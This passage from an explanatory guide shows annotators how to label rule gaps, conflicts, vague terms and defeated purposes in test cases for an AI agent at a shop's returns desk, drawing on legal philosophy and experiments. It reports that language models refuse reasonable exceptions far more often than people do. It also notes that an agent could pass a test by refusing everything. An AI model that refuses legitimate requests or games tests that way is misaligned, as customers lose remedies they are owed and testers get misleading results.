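A combining algorithm is a ranking rule, so case C is governed under most of them. The answer depends on which algorithm the author chose and, under "first-applicable", on the order of the rules. The exception is "only-one-applicable", which returns Indeterminate whenever more than one policy applies, even if they agree, as R1 and R3 do about the unused, defective kettle. A tester who used that result to find conflicts would therefore also flag cases where the policies agree.

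The last two algorithms never return NotApplicable or Indeterminate. "Deny-unless-permit" gives case B the same result as an ordinary late return. A "deny-biased" enforcement component can have the same effect, because it refuses every request that has not received a Permit. OASIS strongly recommends turning NotApplicable into Deny for security, because the same web address can be written in several ways. If NotApplicable were treated as Permit, an intruder could get in by using a spelling that the policy writer had not foreseen.

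This default is a problem for a test of whether agents notice gaps. If the shop's software used "deny-overrides" and refused everything without a Permit, cases B and C and every late return would end in refusal. An agent could match all these results by refusing every time, without noticing that the rules differ. Whether case B is still silent depends on who chose the default. If the shop adopted it as a rule, it is a closure rule and governs the case, but if an engineer added it as a precaution, the shop has not decided anything about parcels.

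A default can even create a conflict. Bruns and Huth discuss a city that merges the policies of two libraries. One library lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy doesn't cover the case. Combining "yes" with this gap gives "yes", which is intuitively right. But if each library first turns its gaps into refusals, the second contributes a "no", the combined value becomes "both", and a further default that turns conflicts into refusals keeps the public out. The same could happen if a company combines two departments' instructions for an agent and each set ends with "refuse anything else". Bruns and Huth conclude that it may be better to apply the default once, after combining the policies. Testers who derive labels from a formal policy should likewise record the four-valued result before applying any default.

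### Whether conflicts are real

Some philosophers hold that rules never truly conflict. Part of the support for this view comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Goble sets out an argument from two principles that many logicians accept. The argument applies directly to case C.

1. The desk ought to refund the kettle (R3).
2. The desk ought not to refund the kettle (R2).
3. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both. So the desk ought both to refund the kettle and not to refund it.
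4. If someone ought to do something, they can do it. So the desk can both refund the kettle and not refund it.

The last line is false, so we must reject at least one of the two duties or one of the two principles. A defender of the "no conflict" view rejects a duty, holding that R2 and R3 are rough summaries and that a careful statement of them would include their exceptions. If R2 means "must not refund a used item unless it is defective", the desk must give the refund and the rules do not conflict.

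But the text equally supports reading R3 as "must refund a defective item unless it is used", and then the desk must refuse. An annotator who picks one reading adds a ranking to the rules and treats it as if it were already there. Hansson's account of law also counts against the idea that the rules already contain the exceptions. In his example, a country whose law lets employers hire and fire as they please adds a right not to suffer discrimination. Parliament leaves both rules in force, and the conflict has to be resolved each time it arises, sometimes in favour of one rule and sometimes the other.

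In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) defends a subtler version. He distinguishes prima facie obligations, which other obligations can outweigh, from the obligations that remain after everything is considered. Prima facie obligations can conflict insolubly, but then the only remaining obligation is to satisfy one or the other. Ada must go to the circus or to the meeting, and may not stay at home. This is useful guidance for Ada, but not for the desk in case C, because the desk will either refund the kettle or not refund it, and either choice satisfies the obligation.

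Goble takes the appearance of conflict more seriously, because conflicts seem common and a logic of obligation should be able to describe them. His survey covers systems that give up the principle in line 3 and others that give up the one in line 4. In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), he finds several earlier proposals unsatisfactory and offers a new logic that allows genuine conflicts. Such a logic must also avoid what Glavaničová and Pascucci call a normative explosion, in which two conflicting rules imply every obligation, so that the clash over the kettle would oblige the desk to post parcels.

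The philosopher John Horty uses default reasoning, in which conclusions hold unless something defeats them. He treats a rule as a default that supports an action unless a stronger one supports the opposite. Since R2 and R3 are unranked, there are two acceptable lines of reasoning, one ending in a refund and the other in a refusal. One can then say that the desk has both duties, without combining them as in line 3, or that it has only the duties on which both lines of reasoning agree. The second option resembles Brink's. Default reasoning can describe the conflict, but it does not show which account of the final duty is correct.

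The dispute matters less for the label than for the response a test should expect. A strict "no conflict" view would call case C governed, but an annotator can use that label only if the text supplies the exception, for example through the word "unless". Otherwise Brink, Goble and Horty could all accept the label "rule conflict", because it describes the written rules, not the desk's final duty. As for the response, on Brink's view an agent that does either thing has done nothing wrong. On Goble's, it has failed to do something it ought to have done, and a tester could reasonably expect it to say so to the customer or the manager.

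### Testing a case for conflict

An annotator can test for rule conflict in four steps.

1. List every rule that applies to the case and write down what each requires, forbids or permits. If a missing fact or a borderline term makes this impossible, use the label for that problem.
2. Look for a course of action that obeys all of them, including ones that the customer did not ask for. If there is one, and it doesn't deprive a permission of its effect, there is no conflict. If a rule demands something that would be impossible even without the others, record that instead.
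3. Look for a ranking in the text or in the annotation guide's list. If it leaves one answer, the case is governed by ranking, provided that the answer serves the purpose of the rules.
4. Otherwise use the label "rule conflict", cite the clashing rules, and record whether the ranking is absent, contradictory or unclear.

The second step can show that an apparent conflict is not a real one. Suppose R3 required "a remedy" for a defective item instead of a refund. The customer with the used, defective kettle demands her money back, which R2 forbids, so the case looks like case C. The desk can obey both rules by repairing or replacing the kettle, so an agent that reports a conflict is wrong. If the shop can do neither, a refund may be the only remedy left, and then the rules do conflict. If the description doesn't say what the shop can do, the case has a missing fact.

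In the other hard example, only one rule applies. The desk must replace a defective kettle on the day the customer returns it, but two customers arrive together with defective kettles and the shop has one kettle left. The desk could satisfy either customer but not both. This fits Goble's definition and resembles promising to meet two friends in different places at the same time, which Glavaničová and Pascucci give as a conflict from a single source. The annotator should count each application of the rule separately and label the case "rule conflict". The shop can fix the rule by adding a tie-breaker, such as serving whoever joined the queue first. Until it does, a test should accept a replacement for either customer and fail an agent that gives the last kettle to neither.

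## Cases in which a rule's term is borderline

The staff in case D know every relevant fact about the shoes, which were worn for one evening, but they still can't say whether R1 requires a refund or R2 forbids one. This is vague application because the only doubt is whether a rule's term, here "used", fits the facts.

Philosophers would call the shoes a borderline case of "used". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vague term is standardly defined as one that has borderline cases, and no amount of investigation can settle some of them. In its example, a man with two heads loses one, and nothing about the man or the word settles whether he has been decapitated. We could stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but that would replace the question with a different one that sounds the same. Stipulating is enough for a shop, because it only needs to tell its staff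 what to do from now on, not find out what "used" meant all along.

A term can be vague in two ways, which *Vagueness and linguistics* illustrates with "tall" and "clever". Being tall depends only on height, and the doubt is how much is enough, whereas being clever depends on several things, and a person may do well on some and badly on others. If the shop cares only about hours of wear, "used" is like "tall", and the shop can define it with a number. If missing tags, creases and opened packaging also matter, "used" is like "clever", and the shop has to say how to weigh them together. An annotator should note which kind of vagueness the case involves. Otherwise the shop may add "more than two hours of wear" to the rule when the dispute was about missing tags.

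### Ambiguity, open texture and missing facts

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that researchers don't use "vague" and "ambiguous" consistently. In the stricter usage, an ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. Suppose a customer posts an unused kettle on day 29 and it reaches the shop on day 32. "Returns within 30 days" could mean that she sends it by then or that the shop receives it by then. Each meaning gives a definite answer, so the shop only has to choose one. With the shoes, the shop has no distinct meanings to choose between, so it has to decide for itself where the term stops applying.

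Open texture is the possibility that a term which has always been clear will become unclear in a case nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to law. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought rule-makers could avoid such uncertainty only in a world with a limited number of features, all known in advance.

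Something similar could happen at the returns desk if the shop started selling phones. A customer might return one in its sealed box after activating the subscription that came with it, and it would be unclear whether the phone was "used". Whoever wrote R1 and R2 was thinking of kettles and shoes, and the term had previously been clear for items in sealed boxes.

Alchourrón and Bulygin denied that unforeseen cases of this kind make a set of rules incomplete. Rule-makers regulate types of case, so they don't have to imagine every event. The phone belongs in one of the existing rows of the table of eight possible cases, but it is hard to say which. The annotator should therefore label the case "vague application" and not "rule silence".

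| Problem | Case at the returns desk | What would settle it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Shoes worn for one evening | A line between used and unused | Vague application |
| Ambiguity | Kettle posted on day 29, received on day 32 | A choice between two meanings of "returns" | Vague application |
| Open texture | Sealed phone with an activated subscription | A decision about a case nobody foresaw | Vague application |
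| Missing fact | Shoes, with no word on whether anyone wore them | One more fact about the shoes | Missing fact |

The first three problems share a label because in each one the facts are complete and the doubt is about a word. An annotator can use a separate field to record which of the three a case involves.

The park rule also shows the limits of this label. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" as an example of a dispute about meaning, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) raises the same question about ambulances and wheelchairs. A motorised wheelchair is plausibly a borderline vehicle, but an ambulance is not, because nobody would hesitate to call it a vehicle if its driver were cutting through the park to get lunch. People hesitate only when the ambulance has a patient to reach, so the doubt is about applying the rule, and the label to consider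 is "defeated purpose".

### Gaps of knowledge and gaps of recognition

Alchourrón and Bulygin insisted that neither a gap of knowledge (a missing fact) nor a gap of recognition (a borderline term) is a defect of the rules. If every row of the table has a solution, then every event has one too, including the return of the shoes, even when we don't know which.

They nevertheless thought gaps of recognition were more serious. A court that lacks a fact can use a legal presumption, for example that people act in good faith, and decide the case as if it knew the fact. Definitions can make a term less vague, but some vagueness always remains.

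Navarro sets out an objection to this distinction in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006). Alchourrón and Bulygin say that every event belongs to exactly one row. This implies that "used" has a sharp boundary and that the shoes fall on one side of it, even if nobody can tell which. Vagueness is then a kind of ignorance, a view philosophers call the epistemic theory. But when a fact is missing, we also don't know whether the statement "these shoes are used" is true or false, so it is hard to see what separates the two gaps.

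One possible answer is that more facts would help in one situation but not the other. In Navarro's example, we would know that Juan had poisoned Pedro if we had seen him slip poison into Pedro's coffee. But suppose Juan stirs in the poison openly and then invites Pedro to drink. We could know everything that happened and still doubt whether this was homicide or assisted suicide. Navarro replies that some plain facts are just as impossible to know. Nobody will ever know, for instance, how many blades of grass grew on the Harvard campus on a particular morning in 1903, an example he borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

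Another answer is that we can redefine a word but can't change the past. Navarro objects that a new definition doesn't reveal whether the shoes were used in the old sense. It replaces the old concept with a sharper one, so the desk can decide without knowing. Presumptions likewise let it decide when facts are missing. Courts even use similar devices for vague words, as when they read an unclear criminal statute in the accused's favour. Navarro concludes that gaps of recognition are at most a special type of gap of knowledge.

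His argument succeeds against Alchourrón and Bulygin, but it depends on the epistemic theory. On the rival semantic theory, there may be no fact about whether the shoes are used. If so, the two gaps differ in kind, because in the other gap the fact exists whether or not anyone knows it.

Annotators can keep the distinction without choosing between these theories, because they need it to decide whether to change the case description or the rules. If a fact is missing, like the day of return, adding it to the description is enough. In case D, no added detail about the shoes will help, even if "used" has a hidden boundary, so the shop has to change the rules. Facts that no one can find out, like those about Quine's blades of grass, are less of a problem here than in court, since the author of a test case can decide what happened.

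Navarro's point about presumptions matters for annotation. If the shop's rules included "When in doubt, treat an item as unused", the desk would have to refund the shoes in case D and shoes with an unknown history. The rules would then govern both cases, although "used" would be as vague as before. The annotator should therefore look for such a rule before using either label.

### Why borderline cases look like conflict or silence

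A member of staff asked about the shoes in case D might say "they're used and they're not". Taken literally, this puts the shoes under both R1 and R2, so the case looks like a rule conflict. Another might say "they're not really used, but they're not unused either". On that answer neither rule applies, so the case looks like rule silence. Experiments suggest that both reactions are common.

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5'4" to 6'6". For each man, the students marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5'11", and the students gave these answers about him:

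| Statement about the 5'11" man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the apparent contradiction "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Of the 34 who accepted it, 22 also accepted "neither". If these 22 had been labelling test cases, they would have had grounds to label the same case both "conflict" and "silence". Few students chose "can't tell", and Alxatib and Pelletier take this as evidence against the idea that people treat vagueness as ignorance of a hidden boundary. But this is evidence about how people think of vague words, and a boundary could exist even if nobody believed in it.

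Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found a similar pattern with a different method. He showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student saw one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated it for every pair from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement was highest for the third pair, at 4.1. Students disagreed about which pair was borderline, so that average understates how strongly individuals agreed. Most gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. For 76 of the 149 students, agreement rose towards the middle pairs and then fell. Only 14 students answered 1 for every pair, as someone who rejected every contradiction would.

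Ripley also tested "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which contains "near" only once, and students agreed with that too. This is evidence against explaining the effect by ambiguity, with students understanding "near" in one sense in the first half of the earlier sentence and in another sense in the second half.

Alxatib and Pelletier's own explanation, which is useful for labelling, starts from the idea that a vague word has several acceptable precise definitions. A man is tall in the strict sense if he fits all of them, and in the loose sense if he fits at least one. People normally prefer the strict sense because it is more informative, and in that sense a borderline man is neither tall nor not tall. "Tall and not tall" can never be true in the strict sense, so listeners switch to the loose sense, in which it correctly describes a borderline man.

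The same idea distinguishes case D from cases of conflict and silence. "Worn outdoors" and "worn at all" are both acceptable definitions of "used". The table shows what the rules yield under each.

| Case | "Used" means worn outdoors | "Used" means worn at all |
|---|---|---|
| D: shoes worn indoors for one evening, day 10 | Refund (R1) | No refund (R2) |
| D, after the shop deletes R2 | Refund (R1) | Silence |
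| The same shoes with a broken heel, day 10 | Refund (R1, R3) | Conflict (R2, R3) |
| The same shoes, day 40 | No refund (R4) | No refund (R2, R4) |

In case D the rules give exactly one answer under each definition of "used", but the two answers differ. In case C, R2 and R3 conflict under any sensible definition, and in case B no rule applies under any definition. An annotator will mislabel case D by pooling the two columns, which makes the rules seem to conflict, or by counting only the rules that apply in both, which makes it seem that no rule applies.

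A program's output can lead to the same mistake. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a program that models criminal law. Whether taking an object is robbery or snatch theft depends on how closely the object adheres to the victim's body, and nobody can describe that closeness objectively. The program therefore works through several possible levels and returns a separate solution for each. A tester who saw only the combined list, which includes both crimes, might conclude that two rules conflict. A user can also rule out some levels with new evidence, such as a photograph that shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist. To the extent that a photograph can remove the doubt, the case was missing a fact.

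The second row of the table shows why the label must name the term in doubt. Once the shop has deleted R2, case D either gets a refund or falls under no rule (silence), depending on how "used" is defined. If the annotator wrote only "uncovered", or even "vague application", the shop might define "used" to include one evening's wear and then find that no rule covers the shoes. From a label such as "vague application: 'used'; refund or silence", the shop would know that it may also need a new rule. The shoes with the broken heel need a similar note, since one definition settles the case and the other creates a conflict. In the last row the term is just as vague, but the answer is the same either way, so the case is governed.

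A single disagreement score does not show these differences. Dong and colleagues ask each rater whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A yes to the first question sets q = 1, a yes to the second sets q′ = 1, and a no sets the corresponding value to 0. The rater's judgement is x = (q + 1 − q′)/2. The disagreement score for the case ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average of x over all raters.

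Their example is the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may think the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, so that x = ½. If every rater agrees, the score is 1, the maximum. The score would also be 1 if every rater thought a policy both permitted and prohibited something, or if raters split evenly over a borderline word, half saying "permitted" and half "prohibited". A policy that is silent, one that contradicts itself and one with a vague term can therefore all receive the same score.

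Dong and colleagues divide the score into doubt within each rater and differences between raters, which separates the even split from the other two. The raw answers allow finer distinctions, because "no" to both questions suggests that the rules are silent and "yes" to both suggests that they conflict. But the students in the line-up experiment gave both types of answer about a borderline man. Raters' answers can therefore point to a problem, but the annotator still has to go through the definitions to identify it.

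### How consistently language models apply vague terms

American judges have started to ask language models about borderline words. In one case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In a later case, about a robber who had threatened someone with a gun, he asked models about the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained".

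In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such answers are. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts, and each scenario depends on the meaning of a term. They put every scenario to 15 models in nine phrasings with the same content. Some phrasings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the customer was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed that she was. Of the 2,070 scenario-model pairs, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine phrasings, and five of those came from GPT-4, the strongest model in the test.

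The figure makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Four of the nine phrasings produced two thirds of the deviating answers. Most of those four contain a negation or the word "disagree", and some would confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine phrasings for 68 of the 138 scenarios. The models are also old now. *Speaking of Language* reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones, though they still occasionally give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no.

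Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people who had judged the same scenarios. With the simplest phrasing and a threshold fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, an artist fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

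The study's design limits its use as a test of whether agents notice borderline terms. The people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose yes or no, so no model could report that a term was borderline. Changes of verdict don't identify the borderline scenarios either, because the models changed their verdicts on nearly every scenario.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is doesn't work well either. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 campus speech policies to 20 real controversies and measured how much they disagreed. A model's direct ratings of ambiguity were only weakly related to that disagreement. Simulated raters that each applied the policies to specific cases did better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. That correlation is moderate and comes from a single subject area, but it supports judging terms against cases rather than in isolation.

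### Testing a case for vague application

An annotator can test for vague application in four steps.

1. Fix all the facts. If somebody objects that a further fact would settle the case, add it to the description or use the label "missing fact".
2. Name the term in doubt, and look for a definition or a presumption anywhere in the agent's instructions. If there is none, write down at least two definitions that a competent reader of the rules could accept.
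3. Work out what the rules yield under each definition. If they give the same single answer every time, the term does no harm and the case is governed, provided that the answer serves the purpose of the rules. If every definition leaves the case silent, or every definition leaves a conflict, use that label.
4. If the results differ and at least one definition would settle the case, the label is "vague application". Record the term and the result under each definition.

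The first step can change the label of case D. An annotator might object that the condition of the soles matters, because everyone would call shoes with scuffed soles used. The description should then say that the soles are clean. If staff still disagree about whether the shoes are used, the doubt is about what "used" means.

In a harder example, two terms are in doubt. The shoes worn for one evening also have a loose thread, and it is unclear whether that makes them "defective". Defining "defective" alone can't settle the case, because the desk still wouldn't know whether the shoes are used. A definition of "used" can settle it if it excludes one evening's wear, because R1 then requires a refund whether or not the shoes are defective. If the definition includes one evening's wear, R2 forbids the refund, but R3 requires it if the loose thread is a defect. The annotator should name "used"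 as the main term in doubt and "defective" as a term the shop may have to define next.

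## Cases in which a clear rule defeats its own purpose

The label "defeated purpose" is for cases in which a rule clearly applies, but following it works against the reason for having it. Case E is a mild example. R4 is meant to stop people keeping goods for a season and then returning them. The customer came on day 31 because the shop was shut on day 30, so refusing her a refund only fails to serve that purpose. In a more serious case, the desk must switch on every returned appliance so that faulty ones don't hurt anybody, and a customer returns a kettle that gave her an electric shock. Following the rule could cause the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. The label covers both cases because each requires the shop to write an exception.

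### Rules that cover too much or too little

According to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, even a well-written rule will sometimes miss its purpose, because it regulates a type of action that only tends to affect the result the rule-maker wants. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) illustrates this with John, who wants a clean flat and puts up a sign saying "no shoes allowed in the house". A friend who tries on brand-new shoes inside breaks the rule without dirtying the floor, which Schauer calls overinclusion. Another friend, who has just walked barefoot through mud, obeys the rule but leaves tracks, which is underinclusion.

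R4 has both faults, as the table shows.

| | The customer has kept the item for a season | She has not |
|---|---|---|
| R4 applies | Ski jacket, returned in spring on day 120 | Case E (overinclusion) |
| R4 does not apply | Christmas lights, bought on 5 December and returned on 2 January (underinclusion) | Unused kettle, day 10 |

The customer returns the Christmas lights on day 28, so R4 doesn't apply, although she has done just what the shop wanted to prevent. R2 happens to apply, because the lights have hung in her window for weeks. If the shop had deleted R2, no rule would apply. A rule that covers too little can therefore produce a case that looks like silence, and the annotator should label it "rule silence" because the desk has no rule to follow. The annotator should still note the purpose of R4, because it suggests how the shop would want to fill the gap. People also exploit underinclusion,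 as when an airline passenger who isn't allowed to change a flight cancels it and books another.

A famous exchange in 1958 centred on overinclusion. Hart had argued that the words of his park rule are enough to exclude an ordinary car. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as the car, but Fuller thought it obvious that the rule does not forbid the memorial. He concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule covers a case, even an easy one, without considering what the rule is for.

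If Fuller is right, the label "defeated purpose" has no use, because a rule's purpose limits what the rule covers, and so the rule could never clearly apply to a case against that purpose. On Hart's view, the park rule does cover the truck, and the result is bad. Anyone who uses the label agrees with Hart at least that the text of a rule can sometimes be enough to determine the answer.

### Solutions that ignore a relevant property

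Alchourrón and Bulygin called a case like E an axiological gap, meaning a gap from the point of view of somebody's values. As Rodríguez sets out their definition, a property is relevant in a set of rules if its presence or absence changes the solution while everything else stays the same. A case is an axiological gap if it meets two conditions:

- the rules give it a solution;
- some property ought to be relevant to it but is not relevant in the rules.

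In case E, the property is that the shop was shut on day 30. R4 forbids the refund whether or not the shop was shut. If the closure ought to matter, the case is an axiological gap. It can't also be an ordinary gap, because the first condition for an axiological gap is that the rules give the case a solution, and in an ordinary gap they give none.

Alchourrón and Bulygin's own example is a German criminal case from 1927. The criminal code punished abortion without distinguishing between reasons for it. A doctor had performed one to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The courts acquitted him on the grounds that the code had a gap. They filled it by extending an article on necessity, which covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought the code had no gap, because it clearly required punishment. The courts found this unjust because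 the code ignored a circumstance they considered important.

Their definition excludes cases in which the rule-maker considered the right property and gave it a harsh solution. Suppose another customer brings back an unused kettle on day 31 because she forgot about it. Her case is governed, because she differs from a customer on day 30 only by being a day later, and R4 already takes lateness into account. Refusing her can seem just as pointless, since she hasn't kept the kettle for a season either, but any deadline that staff can apply without argument will turn away some harmless customers. Case E is different because the shop could add "if we are shut on the last day, the next open day counts" without changing the deadline for anyone else.

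The definition leaves open whose values decide what "ought" to be relevant. Rodríguez points out that someone who says a fact ought to be relevant may be criticising the rules by their own standards or interpreting them by the rule-makers' standards. An old law of Bologna, for example, threatened anyone who shed blood in the streets with the severest punishment. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed in the street. Rodríguez reads this as a claim about what the lawmakers cared about, which can be true or false and can be supported by their other laws. He warns that lawyers often present their own values as the lawmakers' because it is hard to prove what the lawmakers would have decided. Only the interpretive claim is suitable for a label, since an annotator's job is to describe the shop's rules,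 not to improve them.

### Whether the label belongs with the others

The main objection to the label is that the text settles case E. An annotator can show that rules are silent, conflicting or vague in application without deciding what the shop ought to do. Calling case E uncovered because the answer is bad brings in the annotator's values, which is close to the mistake Alchourrón and Bulygin saw in the German judgment. The company may also want its agent to refuse. As Struchiner and colleagues explain, Schauer argued that following the words of a rule takes less time and fewer resources than looking for the best outcome every time. He also thought people who look for the best outcome often get it wrong, so those who keep to the words may do better overall.

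An annotator who rejects the label, on the other hand, has to mark case E as governed and use it as a control. An agent that refused the refund without comment would then get full marks. An agent that refused it but pointed out that the shop had been shut on the last day would be marked as raising a false alarm, because the case supposedly has no problem to report. The agent that noticed less would score higher, and the shop would never learn that its rule needs an exception.

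This second argument is better, as long as testers count defeated purposes separately from cases in which the rules give no clear answer. The label also doesn't imply that the agent should pay. Rodríguez describes legal systems in which judges are not allowed to give weight to any property that the lawmakers left out. If the shop had a similar rule, "Staff may not make exceptions", the agent should refuse in case E, perhaps with a note to the manager, even though refusing would still defeat the purpose of R4. The label and the expected response therefore need separate fields.

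The other labels also involve some judgement. The legal philosopher Ricardo Caracciolo argued that calling something even an ordinary gap implies that lawmakers who dealt with some combinations of properties should have dealt with the rest, which is a value judgement. Rodríguez replies that the absence of a rule for a combination is a fact about the rule set, which anyone can report without approving or disapproving. That is a good answer once people agree on what each rule covers.

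The Italian legal philosopher Riccardo Guastini starts from the fact that a clear rule and its purpose may conflict. In *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* (2008), he imagines a lawyer reasoning about a constitution that lets the president veto laws.

1. There are two types of law, ordinary laws and constitutional amendments.
2. The purpose of the veto is to stop laws that violate the constitution.
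3. An amendment changes the constitution, so its content can't violate it.
4. The provision on vetoes must therefore refer only to ordinary laws.
5. So the constitution says nothing about vetoing amendments.

The lawyer has found an ordinary gap. Someone who reads "laws" literally finds no such gap, because the text then covers amendments too. That reader can complain only that the text ignores an important distinction. Guastini concludes that nobody can tell the two types of gap apart without first choosing an interpretation.

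This can happen with case E. One annotator reads R4 literally, finds that it forbids the refund and chooses "defeated purpose". Another uses the purpose to read R4 as applying only to customers who could have come in time, so R4 doesn't apply. R1 and R3 don't apply either, because they require a return within 30 days, so this annotator chooses "rule silence". The two annotators agree about the facts, the text and what the shop wants. They differ only in whether they used the purpose to interpret the rule or to criticise the result.

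An annotation guide can prevent this by telling annotators to read every rule literally first and consider its purpose only afterwards. Annotators need a common reading more than a neutral one, so the literal reading is useful even though Guastini would object that it is also an interpretation, and no more neutral than others. He also doubts claims about what lawmakers intended, since nobody has access to what they were thinking as a body. This is less of a problem for a shop that has written down the purpose of its rules.

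### How people judge the letter and the purpose

Several experiments have varied the text and the purpose of a rule independently. In one by Struchiner and colleagues, 200 volunteers read about four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house and a ban on vehicles in a park. For each rule, the person in the story broke its text, its purpose, both, or neither. Participants had an estimated 62% probability of seeing a violation when the action broke only the text, and 22% when it broke only the purpose. Most participants therefore sided with Hart, though a sizeable minority did not.

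People don't always apply the purpose that the experimenters state. In another of their studies, with 272 volunteers, a restaurant bans dogs so that they don't bother customers. Of those who read about a quiet dog that looks like a toy, 90% said its owner broke the rule, but only 48% said this about a guide dog. Yet participants rated the two dogs almost equally unlikely to bother anyone, at 2.6 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The stated purpose can't explain such a large difference. People were probably applying an exception for guide dogs that they knew from elsewhere, and annotators might do the same.

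Answers also depend on what else the experimenters ask. In a further study, Struchiner and colleagues asked 364 people to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone broke a rule.

| Action | Asked only about the rule or its text | Also asked about moral blame |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text but not the purpose | 3.46 | 4.58 |
| Breaks the purpose but not the text | 3.54 | 3.45 |

When people could express blame separately, they treated the question about the rule as a question about its words. Annotation forms should therefore have separate questions for what the rule's text requires and whether that serves the rule's purpose. With a single question about whether the rules "cover" the case, each annotator may mix the two in their own way.

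Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found a preference for the text in a survey across 15 countries, although its strength varied considerably and legal experts had it more strongly than laypeople. The work, which involved 5,794 people in all, also included a game in which two players had to coordinate without communicating. The incentive to coordinate made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that the words give people with different values an obvious point to agree on. Annotators whose supervisor rewards agreement might drift towards the literal answer for the same reason, and would then label case E "governed".

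Judgements of blame follow the purpose more closely. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable who has not technically broken the law. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, found that children are sensitive to purpose too. In one study, a teacher announces a rule, pictures show that breaking it could get the books dirty, and a child then thinks of a sick friend. Children were more lenient towards a rule-breaker when the rule's purpose remained intact, and they judged identical actions differently when the purpose differed. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) reports that related work by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw (2019) showed this leniency growing between the ages of four and nine.

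Parece and colleagues studied underinclusion by looking at people who obey the words of a request while dodging its point. For example, a man whose housemate tells him to stop bouncing a ball in the kitchen bounces it in the living room instead. The 360 participants expected such a loophole to cause 1.1 points less trouble than open defiance, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.25 when the act was morally wrong, as when a thief told to put back a package puts it back and takes another. An agent that keeps to the text may therefore get little credit for it if the result is harmful.

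### How language models handle exceptions

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 Americans with 13 language models on ten everyday rules, each with six versions of a request for an exception. In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. About 73% of people would process the return, while the models refused most of the time. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

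The torn shirt is a good example of a defeated purpose if the rule exists to stop customers returning shirts they damaged themselves, because the rule ignores who damaged the shirt. Some of the other scenarios don't fit the label. In one, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the cheapest costs $10.01. About 92% of people would buy it, but price is what the limit regulates, so the case resembles the customer who forgot her kettle until day 31. An annotator would need evidence that the friend meant $10 loosely before labelling the case anything but "governed". The same goes for a pizza chain that delivers within 10 miles, where 91% of people refused a customer 25 miles away and 60% accepted one at 10.01 miles.

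Refusal also doesn't show that a model missed the problem, because the answer had to be yes or no. When told to reason about consequences, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour, but it acknowledged that the difference was only a cent and proposed telling the friend about the price. A shop might well prefer that response to a quiet exception.

Telling models to use an ethical theory did little to change their refusals, and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Further training on people's answers helped more. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and the human rate.

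| Model | No further training | Trained on yes/no answers | Trained on answers with explanations | Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

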